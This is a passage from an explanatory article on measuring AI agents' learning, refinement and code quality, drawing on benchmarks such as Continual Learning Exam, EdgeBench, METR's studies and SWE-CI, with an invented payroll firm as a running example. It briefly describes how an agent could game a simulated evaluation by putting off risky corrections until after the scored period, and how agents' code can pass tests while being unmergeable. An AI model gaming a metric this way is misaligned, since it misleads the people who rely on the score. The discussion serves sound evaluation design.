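The largest of these tests is the one that Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continual Learning Exam*. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 ladders, which cover 89 roles in fields from finance to healthcare. Each ladder has five levels, for 600 in total, and comes with real files and simulated versions of programs such as email and chat. In one ladder, the agent works for a team that makes computer chips from an old version of an open design. It does the following:

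1. It compares the old design with the latest version and lists the fixes that affect the team's chips.
2. It uses the list to explain why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings.
3. It adapts the fixes to the old design and repeats the tests from level 2.
4. It shows a security reviewer which fixes matter.
5. It writes a notice of known faults for customers who have already bought the chips.

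Zhao and colleagues designed the ladders around five kinds of knowledge that an agent can reuse:

| Kind of knowledge | Example from the payroll firm |
|---|---|
| Tools and skills | How to trace one person's hours through the system |
| Data dependency | The overtime code that later pay runs use |
| Strategy | Comparing two pay runs before sending the bank file |
| User context | The finance manager wants differences sorted by department |
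| Domain knowledge | The union's rules on overtime |

Zhao and colleagues tested 17 configurations, made from 11 models and four harnesses. An agent had to pass each level of a ladder to reach the next. It could keep notes and skills from one ladder to another, but its weights never changed. In one trial, the agent could submit its work once per level and received no explanation if it failed. In the other, an agent that failed received feedback on which part of the rubric it had missed and could revise and resubmit once.

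These are some of the results:

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions | Complete ladders, two submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 28 of 120 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 23 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 21 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 19 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 4 |

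Sixteen of the 17 configurations did better with two submissions, with a median improvement of 5.3 percentage points. With two submissions, agents passed the first level on a median of 62.5% of ladders and all five levels on a median of 8.3%. Six models ran in both harnesses, and they passed an average of 28% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. The harness therefore matters a great deal, though these two may differ in many ways besides how they store experience.

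The difference between the trials combines the effect of feedback with that of a second attempt, and a second attempt helps even an agent that learns nothing. Suppose an agent passes each attempt half the time by luck. With one submission per level, it clears an average of 19% of the levels on a five-level ladder. With two, its chance of passing each level rises to 75%, and it clears 46%. The actual improvements were much smaller, which suggests that most failures were not bad luck and that the feedback often didn't help the agent fix them. Giving a second attempt without feedback would separate the two effects. But revising a failed submission is improvement within one task, so neither effect measures learning from one task to the next.

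Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring knowledge carried from ladder to ladder would require another run, in which the tester resets the agent's memory before each ladder, but they don't report one. Cost is very unlikely to have been the reason, since the full two-submission run with Opus 5 cost $721. The 47.7% score is good evidence of how well an agent handles connected professional work, but it doesn't show how much the agent learned, because an agent with no memory might have scored nearly as well.

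Even that extra run would measure only learning between ladders, which often belong to different professions. To measure learning within a ladder, testers would have to wipe the agent's memory before each level but leave the files in place. The exam allows this because testers can start at any level with the earlier files supplied. They could take the ladders on which an agent reached level 4 and give that level to a fresh copy of the agent with the same files. If the copy did equally well, the agent would have needed the files but not its memories. That result seems plausible, because the instructions or rubrics of 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels.

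With one submission, the median chance of passing the next level rose from 50% after level 1 to 75% after level 4. This rise is not good evidence of learning, because only agents that had passed every earlier level could attempt level 5, and only on the ladders that suited them. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding that later levels are easier.

Grading also adds uncertainty. A level has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them. The AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria. If the disagreements occurred at random, the AI and human graders would agree on every criterion of an average level only about 42% of the time. Many disagreements would not change the result, because the work fails on other criteria, but some would wrongly end a ladder.

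### When retained state makes an agent worse

An agent can score lower on a second set of tasks even after feedback on the first. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Trainee-Bench, a benchmark that treats the agent as an intern in a simulated company. On Day 1, agents did two to six tasks, such as auditing transactions or attending meetings. They then got feedback on which steps they had missed and wrote lessons for themselves. On Day 2, they did the same kinds of task in the same order, with different details. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33.

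Scores fell on easy tasks (from 0.61 to 0.50 for GPT-4o) and rose slightly on hard ones (from 0.20 to 0.24). Fu and colleagues explain that an agent often failed at a different step on Day 2, so the lesson from Day 1 didn't apply. On easy tasks, it had made few mistakes to learn from, and its few lessons could mislead it. The researchers compare Day 2 only with Day 1, not with a Day 2 run without the lessons, so scores could also have fallen because the details on Day 2 happened to be harder. That wouldn't readily explain why both models improved on hard tasks. Both models are old, and newer ones may write better lessons. GPT-4o was able to use good advice, since hints from people raised its score on a set of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83.

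Other studies from 2026 found similar problems:

- In *Hippo*, performance first improved as an agent's memory grew, then declined and eventually fell below that of the same agent without memory. The agent kept retrieving misleading lessons.
- *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that average accuracy on earlier kinds of task fell from 83.9% to 81.6% after agents had freely updated their memories on new ones.
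- Asawa and colleagues conclude that accumulated state "frequently hurts rather than helps", because agents generalise from too little or hold on to outdated beliefs.

Asawa and colleagues' conclusion needs some qualification, because all 12 systems in their main results had a positive average gain. The harm must therefore have been limited to particular problems and doesn't show in the averages. Retained state can also help substantially when it matches the work. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. The lessons helped only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure they addressed.

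The payroll firm should therefore look at the gain on each task as well as the average. These invented success rates produce the averages for tasks 7 to 12:

| Task | Retained state | Wiped | Unrelated job | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. First pay run under the new rule | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 8. Database update | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 9. Overtime across midnight | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
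| 10. Unlinked task | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 11. Unlinked task | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 12. December pay run | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Tasks 7 and 9 account for three-quarters of the total gain. On task 12, the agent does worse with its retained state than without it. The firm reads the agent's notes and finds the line "The depot's clock is an hour slow." The note was true when the agent wrote it during task 2, but the clock is slow only in summer. In December, the agent adds an hour to every depot employee's shift, while the copy with no notes pays them correctly.

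The firm checks whether the note is responsible by adding the words "in summer" to it and rerunning task 12 with everything else unchanged. If the success rate rises above 0.46, the rest of what the agent remembered was useful, but the badly worded note did more harm than the rest did good. If the rate stays near 0.38, something else in the notes is causing the harm, and the firm can remove them one at a time until it finds the cause.

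## Testing exploration and refinement within a task

An agent can also get better at a task while doing it. The payroll firm's programmer wrote a program to compare two pay runs, and her first version flagged far too much. She tried it on old data, saw which warnings were useless, and rewrote it. To test whether an agent can do this, the firm has to track the quality of one piece of work as the agent spends time and money on it.

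### What makes a task call for exploration or refinement

A task calls for exploration when the candidate must find an important fact that nobody has supplied. It calls for refinement when attempts produce informative feedback and a decent first attempt can still be improved.

Task 2 is mostly exploration, because the repair is short once the candidate knows why depot staff appear to arrive early. Task 3, the comparison program, is mostly refinement. Any competent programmer can list every difference between two pay runs, but picking out the ones that need someone's attention usually takes several attempts.

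A small change to the materials can remove either property. If the ticket for task 2 mentions that the depot's clock never changes to summer time, the candidate has nothing left to find. If the firm in task 3 defines an unusual difference as any change in net pay above 10%, and supplies a program that checks the list against this definition, the candidate can keep patching until the check passes, without ever judging which warnings would be useful. Once the list passes, there is nothing left to improve.

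The firm therefore grades task 3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It plants realistic errors in old pay runs, and the candidate's program gains marks for each planted error it flags and loses marks for false alarms. After each submission, the candidate learns its score and sees two of the program's false alarms, but not the errors the program missed. The final score comes from other pay runs, on which the candidate has had no feedback.

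### Quality against cost

The natural measure is a curve that plots the quality of the best work so far against the money spent so far. To draw it, the tester saves a copy of the work at regular intervals and scores the copies without showing the candidate the results. Spending should include the cost of the model's tokens, the computer time for experiments, and the time of anyone who answers questions. The tester can draw the same curve for people by converting their hours into wages.

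An ordinary test score is one point on this curve. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) considers one point enough if the curve is nearly flat at a reasonable budget. If more spending would still improve the work considerably, the score depends partly on how much the tester spent.

The curves for people and agents can also cross. RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with human experts on AI research problems and plotted the results against both time and money. According to a later post by METR (2026), agents did better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones. A test at a single budget would have shown only which group did better at that budget. The agents of 2024 are long out of date, so the crossing point has probably moved, but the method still works.

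METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly and then run out, while people keep finding others. This would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the improvement, since the agent would mostly find the same ones the second time.

### One long run against several restarts

An agent's curve can rise even when the agent is not refining its work. The curve records the best result so far, so it cannot fall, and unrelated guesses would raise it whenever one happened to beat the previous best. The most important control is to divide the same total budget among several independent attempts, each starting from nothing, and keep the best result. This control tests for refinement within a task, just as wiping the retained state tests for learning gain across tasks.

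Suppose, with invented figures, that one $80 run on task 3 reaches a quality of 0.62, while eight $10 restarts average 0.47 and the best of them reaches 0.58. If the firm compared the long run with the average restart, it would credit refinement with a gain of 0.15. But picking the best of the eight restarts already gains 0.11, so continuing a single run adds only 0.04.

Luck alone can produce a gain of 0.11. If the restarts' scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of eight will average 1.42 × 0.08 = 0.11 above the mean.

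The remaining 0.04 could also be luck. If long runs vary as much as restarts do, repeating the whole comparison ten times would cost $1,600 and give a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.11. Repeating it forty times would cost $6,400 and narrow the interval to 0.01 to 0.07.

The long run may also win only because a $10 restart is too short to finish a working program. The firm can check this with two restarts at $40 each. If the better one also reaches 0.62, continuing the long run beyond $40 did no better than starting again.

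### A study of runs lasting up to 72 hours

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in July by ByteDance's Seed team, studies how agents improve during long runs. It uses 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The recorded effort of human experts averages 57.2 hours per task. Five models each worked on every task three times, for 12 hours each time.

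The agents had two sources of feedback. They could run their own tests as often as they liked, and they could submit work to a judge in a separate environment, which returned a score or a diagnosis based on hidden tests. The researchers also scored the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent.

In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to recreate a published analysis of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Only 27 submissions raised that score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came after the judge's separate scores for each part showed that most of the missing marks were for the speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent then worked on that part alone and raised the part's score from 64.2 to 89.0 in 17 submissions. It would have had a harder time finding the weak part if the judge had returned only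 a total.

Stronger agents generally kept a copy of their best solution, made focused changes and undid those that failed. Weaker ones changed several unrelated things at once or relied too much on their own tests. Claude Opus 4.8 finished ahead of GPT-5.5 with fewer submissions, so submitting more often was not enough to win.

#### The log-sigmoid curve

When Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores over all tasks, each model's progress closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

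S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average best score after t hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and β measures how steeply the score rises. The curve is the same kind as the one used to calculate the time horizon, but it rises with time instead of falling.

With invented values of 60 for S_max, 2 hours for t_mid and 0.8 for β, the score is 30 after 2 hours, 48 after 12 and 57 after 72. The last 60 hours add only about 9 points. The real results also levelled off. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12.

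The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's 12-hour average. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point. It also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, though only two models did the longest runs.

This close fit is partly to be expected, because an average of best-so-far scores is smooth and can never fall. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line on a logarithmic time scale fitted much worse, with an error of 0.717. The data are good evidence that progress levels off, but very weak evidence for the log-sigmoid over the other S-shaped curves.

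Zhu and colleagues prefer the log-sigmoid partly because they can derive it. They treat a task as a network of parts in which each solved part helps to unlock its neighbours. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, then

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because few solved parts can help with the rest, and slow at the end because few unsolved parts remain. This explanation is plausible, but the fit does not confirm it, because curves derived in other ways fit nearly as well.

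The formula also assumes a starting score of zero, but agents can start well above that, as with the gravitational-wave agent, whose first scored result was 42.8. The fitted curve therefore mixes the model's prior ability with what it learned during the run. The curve is also smooth only in averages over many tasks. Single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the payroll firm could not use the formula to forecast the rest of a run on task 3.

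#### The restart control and the three-month doubling

The study's restart control is the best evidence that agents build on their earlier work. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is too large to dismiss, but learning may not explain all of it. In the continuous run, the agent kept its files as well as its experience, and two hours may be too short to build a large program. Running two six-hour attempts as well would have helped to separate these explanations.

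Zhu and colleagues also claim that agents' learning speed, measured as the points an agent gains in its first two hours, doubles about every three months. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, they used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points. The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is three doublings, or one every 74 days, somewhat faster than the three months they get by fitting a line to the leading models.

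The study is stronger evidence of a large increase over those seven months than of a steady doubling time. The trend is based on a few leading models and 18 selected tasks. Two models with the same first score may differ in subject knowledge, and the one with more knowledge could improve faster without being better at learning. More frequent submissions don't seem to explain the rise, because a larger share of the newer models' submissions were also improvements. The doubling can't continue for long on these tasks, since an agent that starts at 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.

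### What the improvement would cost in human work

A gain of seven points on a benchmark is hard to compare with a salary. METR proposes expressing improvement in dollars through an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

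To estimate what the human work cost, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. They spent about 142 hours on speed-ups that totalled 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. For the contest's later records, METR used an AI model's estimates of the hours, scaled up to match the contestants' figures, and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

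METR then ran six models from the record of March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 on each run. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. These are the results for the four models whose outcome METR describes individually:

| Model | Expenditure horizon | Speed-up at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,300 | about 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | about 1% |
| GPT-5 | $0 | none |
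| Claude Opus 4.1 | $0 | none |

After spending $3,300, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.3% faster, an improvement that would have cost the same amount in human work. The rest of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the whole contest, so even the best agent's contribution was small.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress at first, but their gains disappeared when METR reran every solution with an apparent improvement at least 40 times. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions will get a lucky time on some of them. The payroll firm guards against the same error by using fresh pay runs for the final score.

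The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated price of human work. At $1,000 for each 1%, the horizons of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fall to $120 and $160, which also reverses their order. At $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The $14,400 figure exceeds METR's stated limit for a run, so it presumably comes from extrapolating the curve. If the price is this uncertain, the horizons are more useful for comparing models than for deciding how much to spend on one.

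Several other limits concern what the agents had to work with:

- The starting record already included some improvements by AI, which probably left fewer for the agents to find.
- In earlier trials from a 2024 record, agents remembered improvements that contestants had made later. METR started the reported runs from a newer record to avoid this.
- The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".
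- METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out.

The method also measures only agents working alone. It needs a problem with one agreed measure of success, steady progress and a known cost of human labor. The payroll firm's task 3 comes closest to meeting these conditions, because its score is a single number and the firm has timed newcomers on it. If agents improve until their curve never drops below the human one, the curves will not cross and there will be no horizon to measure.

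### Finding hidden rules

NanoGPT contestants can read the whole program and know exactly what they are trying to improve. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tests something closer to pure exploration by hiding the rules. In one of its three environments, an agent moves around a grid of letters and has to work out what each letter does. For example, landing on D usually earns one point, but if the agent has less than 10 energy, it loses two points and gains 10 energy. The other two environments hide the rules for transforming sequences of letters and the genetics of an alien species. At the end, the agent describes the rules it has found, and an AI grader compares them with the real ones.

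All five models in the study scored below people. Luo and colleagues found that the agents often settled on an early assumption and kept it despite contrary evidence. More exploration did not reliably help. In the grid, GLM-4.5 scored 7.30 out of 100 with 125 steps and 6.56 with 150. This drop is weak evidence that extra steps do harm, because each rule is worth 20 points and the difference amounts to about one rule across all 32 runs. The persistently low scores are better evidence that extra steps did not reliably help.

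Luo and colleagues also varied the number of hidden rules. GLM-4.5 earned 34.4% of the available points with one rule and only 5.62% with five, and they conclude that the agent's main difficulty is sustaining its reasoning for longer. But multiplying each percentage by the number of rules shows that the agent found an average of 0.34 rules when there was one, and 0.28 whether there were two, three, four or five. It may have found one easy rule in some runs and never worked out the harder ones, or the extra rules may have divided its attention. Reporting which rules it found would distinguish these explanations.

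A test of exploration also has to specify whether the agent can decide when to stop. In the genetics environment, DeepSeek-V3 used an average of 71 tool calls when it had to complete a fixed number of experiments and 12 when it could stop at any time. It scored slightly higher when it could stop at any time. The software in both EdgeBench and METR's speedrun test pushes agents to continue when they try to finish early. If the payroll firm's harness does not do this, its agent may stop long before the point at which those studies measured their agents.

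### A simulated firm

A business simulation combines exploration with delayed feedback. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and it sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media. Competitors and customers' preferences change over time. The score is the cash left at the end.

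Each of the 16 models had three runs, and only three models ever finished with more money than they started with. Their best runs ended with $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so its best result is a poor guide to what an owner could expect. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made less money and fewer decisions per simulated day in their developers' coding harnesses than in the simple harness Chen and colleagues had written.

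A fixed set of rules with no AI model finished with $15.8 million, more than any agent. This shows that an agent could have earned much more. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues chose the rules by trying different versions in the simulator, while an agent had to learn how the market worked during its only attempt.

The simulator also rewards behaviour that most owners would not, because its score counts cash and gives no credit for having a business that could continue on day 501. In its best run, Opus 4.8 built a large customer base but lost all of it partway through, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Both still rank among the top three. An owner who planned to close the firm might be satisfied with these results, but any other owner would prefer Fable 5, which kept its customers into the final week.

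A simulator's omissions can also distort the score. CEO-Bench represents the product by a single quality number and omits legal compliance and security, so neglecting them doesn't lower an agent's score. Chen and colleagues warn that in Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation of a vending-machine business, an AI model playing a supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. To avoid this, they calculate almost all outcomes with fixed formulas.

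The payroll firm would face the same problem if it simulated a year of pay runs and counted only the complaints that arrived by 31 December. An agent could score well by putting off every risky correction until January. To prevent this, the firm could keep the end date secret and have its programmer complete the next pay run using the records and code the agent left.

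## Judging code quality

The payroll firm's programmer, or her successor, will have to read, fix and add to the agent's code for years, so the firm needs to judge the code as well as the pay it calculates.

An automated test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. For the overtime rule in task 6, one test might enter a shift that ends at 10 p.m. and check that the employee receives two hours of evening pay. Such tests take almost no effort to repeat and apply the same standard to every candidate. However, they cover only the cases somebody thought of. They also don't measure whether another programmer could follow the code, whether it fits the design of the rest of the software, whether the agent documented it and wrote enough tests, or how hard it will be to change.

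Tests sometimes reject good code too. Programmers who change an open-source project usually add tests for that change, and benchmark designers reuse these tests to grade AI. OpenAI warns that the tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. For example, a test that requires an exact error message fails any solution that words the message differently.

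### Code that passes its tests and deserves rejection

This invented function works out the extra pay for hours after 8 p.m.:

```python
def evening_pay(site, summer, end, rate):
    if site == "depot" and summer:
        end = end + 1
    if end > 20:
        return (end - 20) * rate * 0.25
    return 0
```

Here `end` is the hour the shift ended by the site's clock, and nobody at the firm starts a shift after 8 p.m. Suppose a depot employee on $20 an hour clocks out at 9 p.m. in July. The depot's clock is an hour slow in summer, so she actually leaves at 10, and the function correctly returns 2 × $20 × 0.25 = $10. The function also passes the firm's tests for winter shifts, for office staff and for shifts that end before 8.

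The programmer would still send the change back, because it adds the depot's extra hour in the overtime code instead of in the one place where the software corrects every site's clock. In the overtime code, the correction fixes only evening pay. If the firm later replaces the depot's clock, someone has to remember to remove this line, or depot staff who work late will get an hour too much evening pay all summer.

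The agent also wrote the 8 p.m. threshold and the 25% rate into the code, although the firm keeps its other pay rates in a settings file that HR can edit. A programmer will therefore have to update the code for the next union agreement. The agent left no comment explaining why the function adds an hour.

None of these faults changes anyone's pay today. The firm could catch one of them with a test that edits the rate in the settings file and checks whether evening pay changes, but someone has to foresee a fault to write a test for it.

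### METR's review of 18 repository tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automated tests with holistic review on real work. METR took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. Each issue had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and it passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of runs.

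METR's staff then picked one run at random for each of 15 issues and judged whether the maintainers could merge the change (add it to the project) without substantial extra work. None of the 15 changes was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of fault.

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
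| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of the five faults. One change that passed was a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. It did the same job as the maintainer's version, but it was longer, checked its inputs redundantly and didn't use an existing function that would have done part of the work. METR thought it would take 15 minutes to fix.

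METR estimated that the 15 changes would each take an average of 42 minutes to repair, and the four that had passed the tests an average of 26 minutes. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time the maintainers took to resolve an issue themselves. Even a change that isn't ready to merge could therefore save a maintainer much of the work, although reviewing it also takes time. METR's own staff made the estimates by comparing the agent's changes with the human ones, and METR describes them as very rough.

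Four changes are also too few to establish how often code that passes its tests is ready. If half of all such changes were ready, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. METR adds that both projects have unusually high standards, which they need because hundreds of people contribute to them. A firm with one programmer might accept a change that stdlib-js would not. The study's largest gap is that nobody reviewed human changes in the same way, so it is unknown how many of those would have passed review.

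### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) filled that gap in March with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had made for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

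The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. Because all of these had once been good enough to merge, METR treats 68% as the ceiling and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all 95 issues, including those where the AI change failed the tests, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

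On average, the maintainers judged the human-written changes to be 90% of the way to something they could merge, so many of the rejections were probably over details that reviewers disagree about.

The ceiling is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes, and a rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%. The model with a rate of 34% would have an adjusted score of 62% if the ceiling were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

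METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise after feedback, as human developers usually do. It therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The human changes had already been through review, so people's first drafts would presumably have done worse than 68%. METR also favored the agents in one respect by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the only fault that all four test-passing changes in the 2025 study had.

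Besides rejecting changes for style, the maintainers rejected some that had passed the tests but did not resolve the issue or broke something else in the project. The mix of faults also varied by model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in that area. All five models are several generations old, so their scores mean little today, but the method can be repeated with new models.

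The choice of grader also changes time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of human completion times. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not that the gap is growing. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference was too small and uncertain to show a growing gap.

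The payroll firm can remove METR's main caveat by allowing one revision. The programmer reviews each change as she would a colleague's, the agent revises it once, and she reviews it again. The firm records both decisions and the time she spends. It should put the newcomers' changes through the same two rounds, mixed with the agent's and with names removed. Last year's solutions would make a poor comparison because she wrote them and would recognise them.

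### Grading code by what the next change costs

When the programmer accepts a change, she is predicting that the code will cause no trouble later. The firm can check that prediction by giving the code to a successor and measuring how much work the next change takes.

Take task 9, the correction for shifts that cross midnight. Suppose the firm has two working versions of the overtime code it builds on, one from the agent and a reference version that the programmer wrote. Newcomers who extend the reference version need 6 hours, and those who extend the agent's version need 9. These figures are invented. Then

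added cost = (9 − 6) / 6 = 50%

If the agent's version saved the firm 10 hours on task 6, four later changes like this one would take 12 extra hours, more than the firm saved.

The 50% is meaningful only if the code is the sole difference between the two groups. The firm has to keep several things the same:

- Both versions must pass the same tests before the successor starts. Otherwise the 9 hours may include time spent on repairing errors.
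- The successors must make the same change and meet the same standard at the end, including review. Someone who leaves a mess for the next person can finish sooner.
- They need the same profession, job context and tools, above all the same access to AI. The firm should assign them to a version at random and not tell them who wrote it. The programmer can't take part, since she knows her own version.
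- Neither author should know what the next change will be, because a forewarned author can prepare for it.

Documentation is an exception. If one author left good notes and the other left none, each successor should get whatever came with the code, because the notes are part of what the firm is judging.

If people vary as much as in the timing example, four newcomers per version give a 95% interval from 16% less work to 168% more. Eight per version narrow the interval to between 5% and 115% more work, and cost (8 × 6 + 8 × 9) × $100 = $12,000. A second follow-on change would also be worthwhile, because a design that makes midnight shifts awkward may make a new bonus easy to add.

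AI agents can serve as successors for much less money. The result then applies to a workplace where agents maintain the code. The firm should use more than one model, because a model may extend code in its own style more easily.

### Benchmarks of repeated change

Several benchmarks apply this idea, but most vary more than the code. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extend their own programs across 36 problems, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches that follow the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that tied its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it. Only the files carry over from one stage to the next, and the agent never sees the tests.

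None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so an old mistake keeps counting against the agent. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for the new stage, and 66.8% when they counted only the tests for its core functions. Averaged over the models, the cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem.

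Part of that increase would probably occur with good code too, because later stages may be harder and the program is larger by then. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately never replace the agent's code with a reference solution, because its early decisions could then no longer cause trouble later. Their approach is right for finding out whether agents get into trouble. Measuring how much of the trouble comes from the agent's earlier code would require having another agent start the later stages from a good version.

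*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from human-written code. Each of its 100 tasks pairs an old version of a real Python project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. An architect agent checks which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A programmer agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a newer release of SWE-CI with 226 tasks.

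Chen and colleagues combine the rounds into a single score:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the share of the missing tests that the agent has gained by round i. It is negative if the project passes fewer tests than it did at the start. When γ is above 1, later rounds count more. Suppose one agent reaches 0.6 in the first of three rounds and stays there, while another goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.0. Both score 0.6 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the second scores 0.77 while the first still scores 0.6.

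The weights are based on the idea that easily changed code helps in later rounds. But the target never changes, so the second agent may simply have worked steadily down a list. An agent could also write messy code and reach the target before the mess causes problems. The benchmark's count of regressions, which are tests that used to pass and now fail, is easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three-quarters of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided regressions in more than half.

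*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) tests one large change instead of a series. In each of 48 tasks, the agent gets a project's release notes and has to turn one release into the next. The human solutions edit 21 files on average, and about 874 tests check the result. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved one task fewer (23%), compared with 73% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-EVO measures whether an agent can make a large change to somebody else's code, but nobody has to build on the result. Le and colleagues acknowledge that even their partial-credit score doesn't fully measure maintainability.

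*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the payroll comparison. The researchers took 1,377 issues from four benchmarks and removed the code inside the functions relevant to each issue. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already resolve the issue. The same model then tried to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human version.

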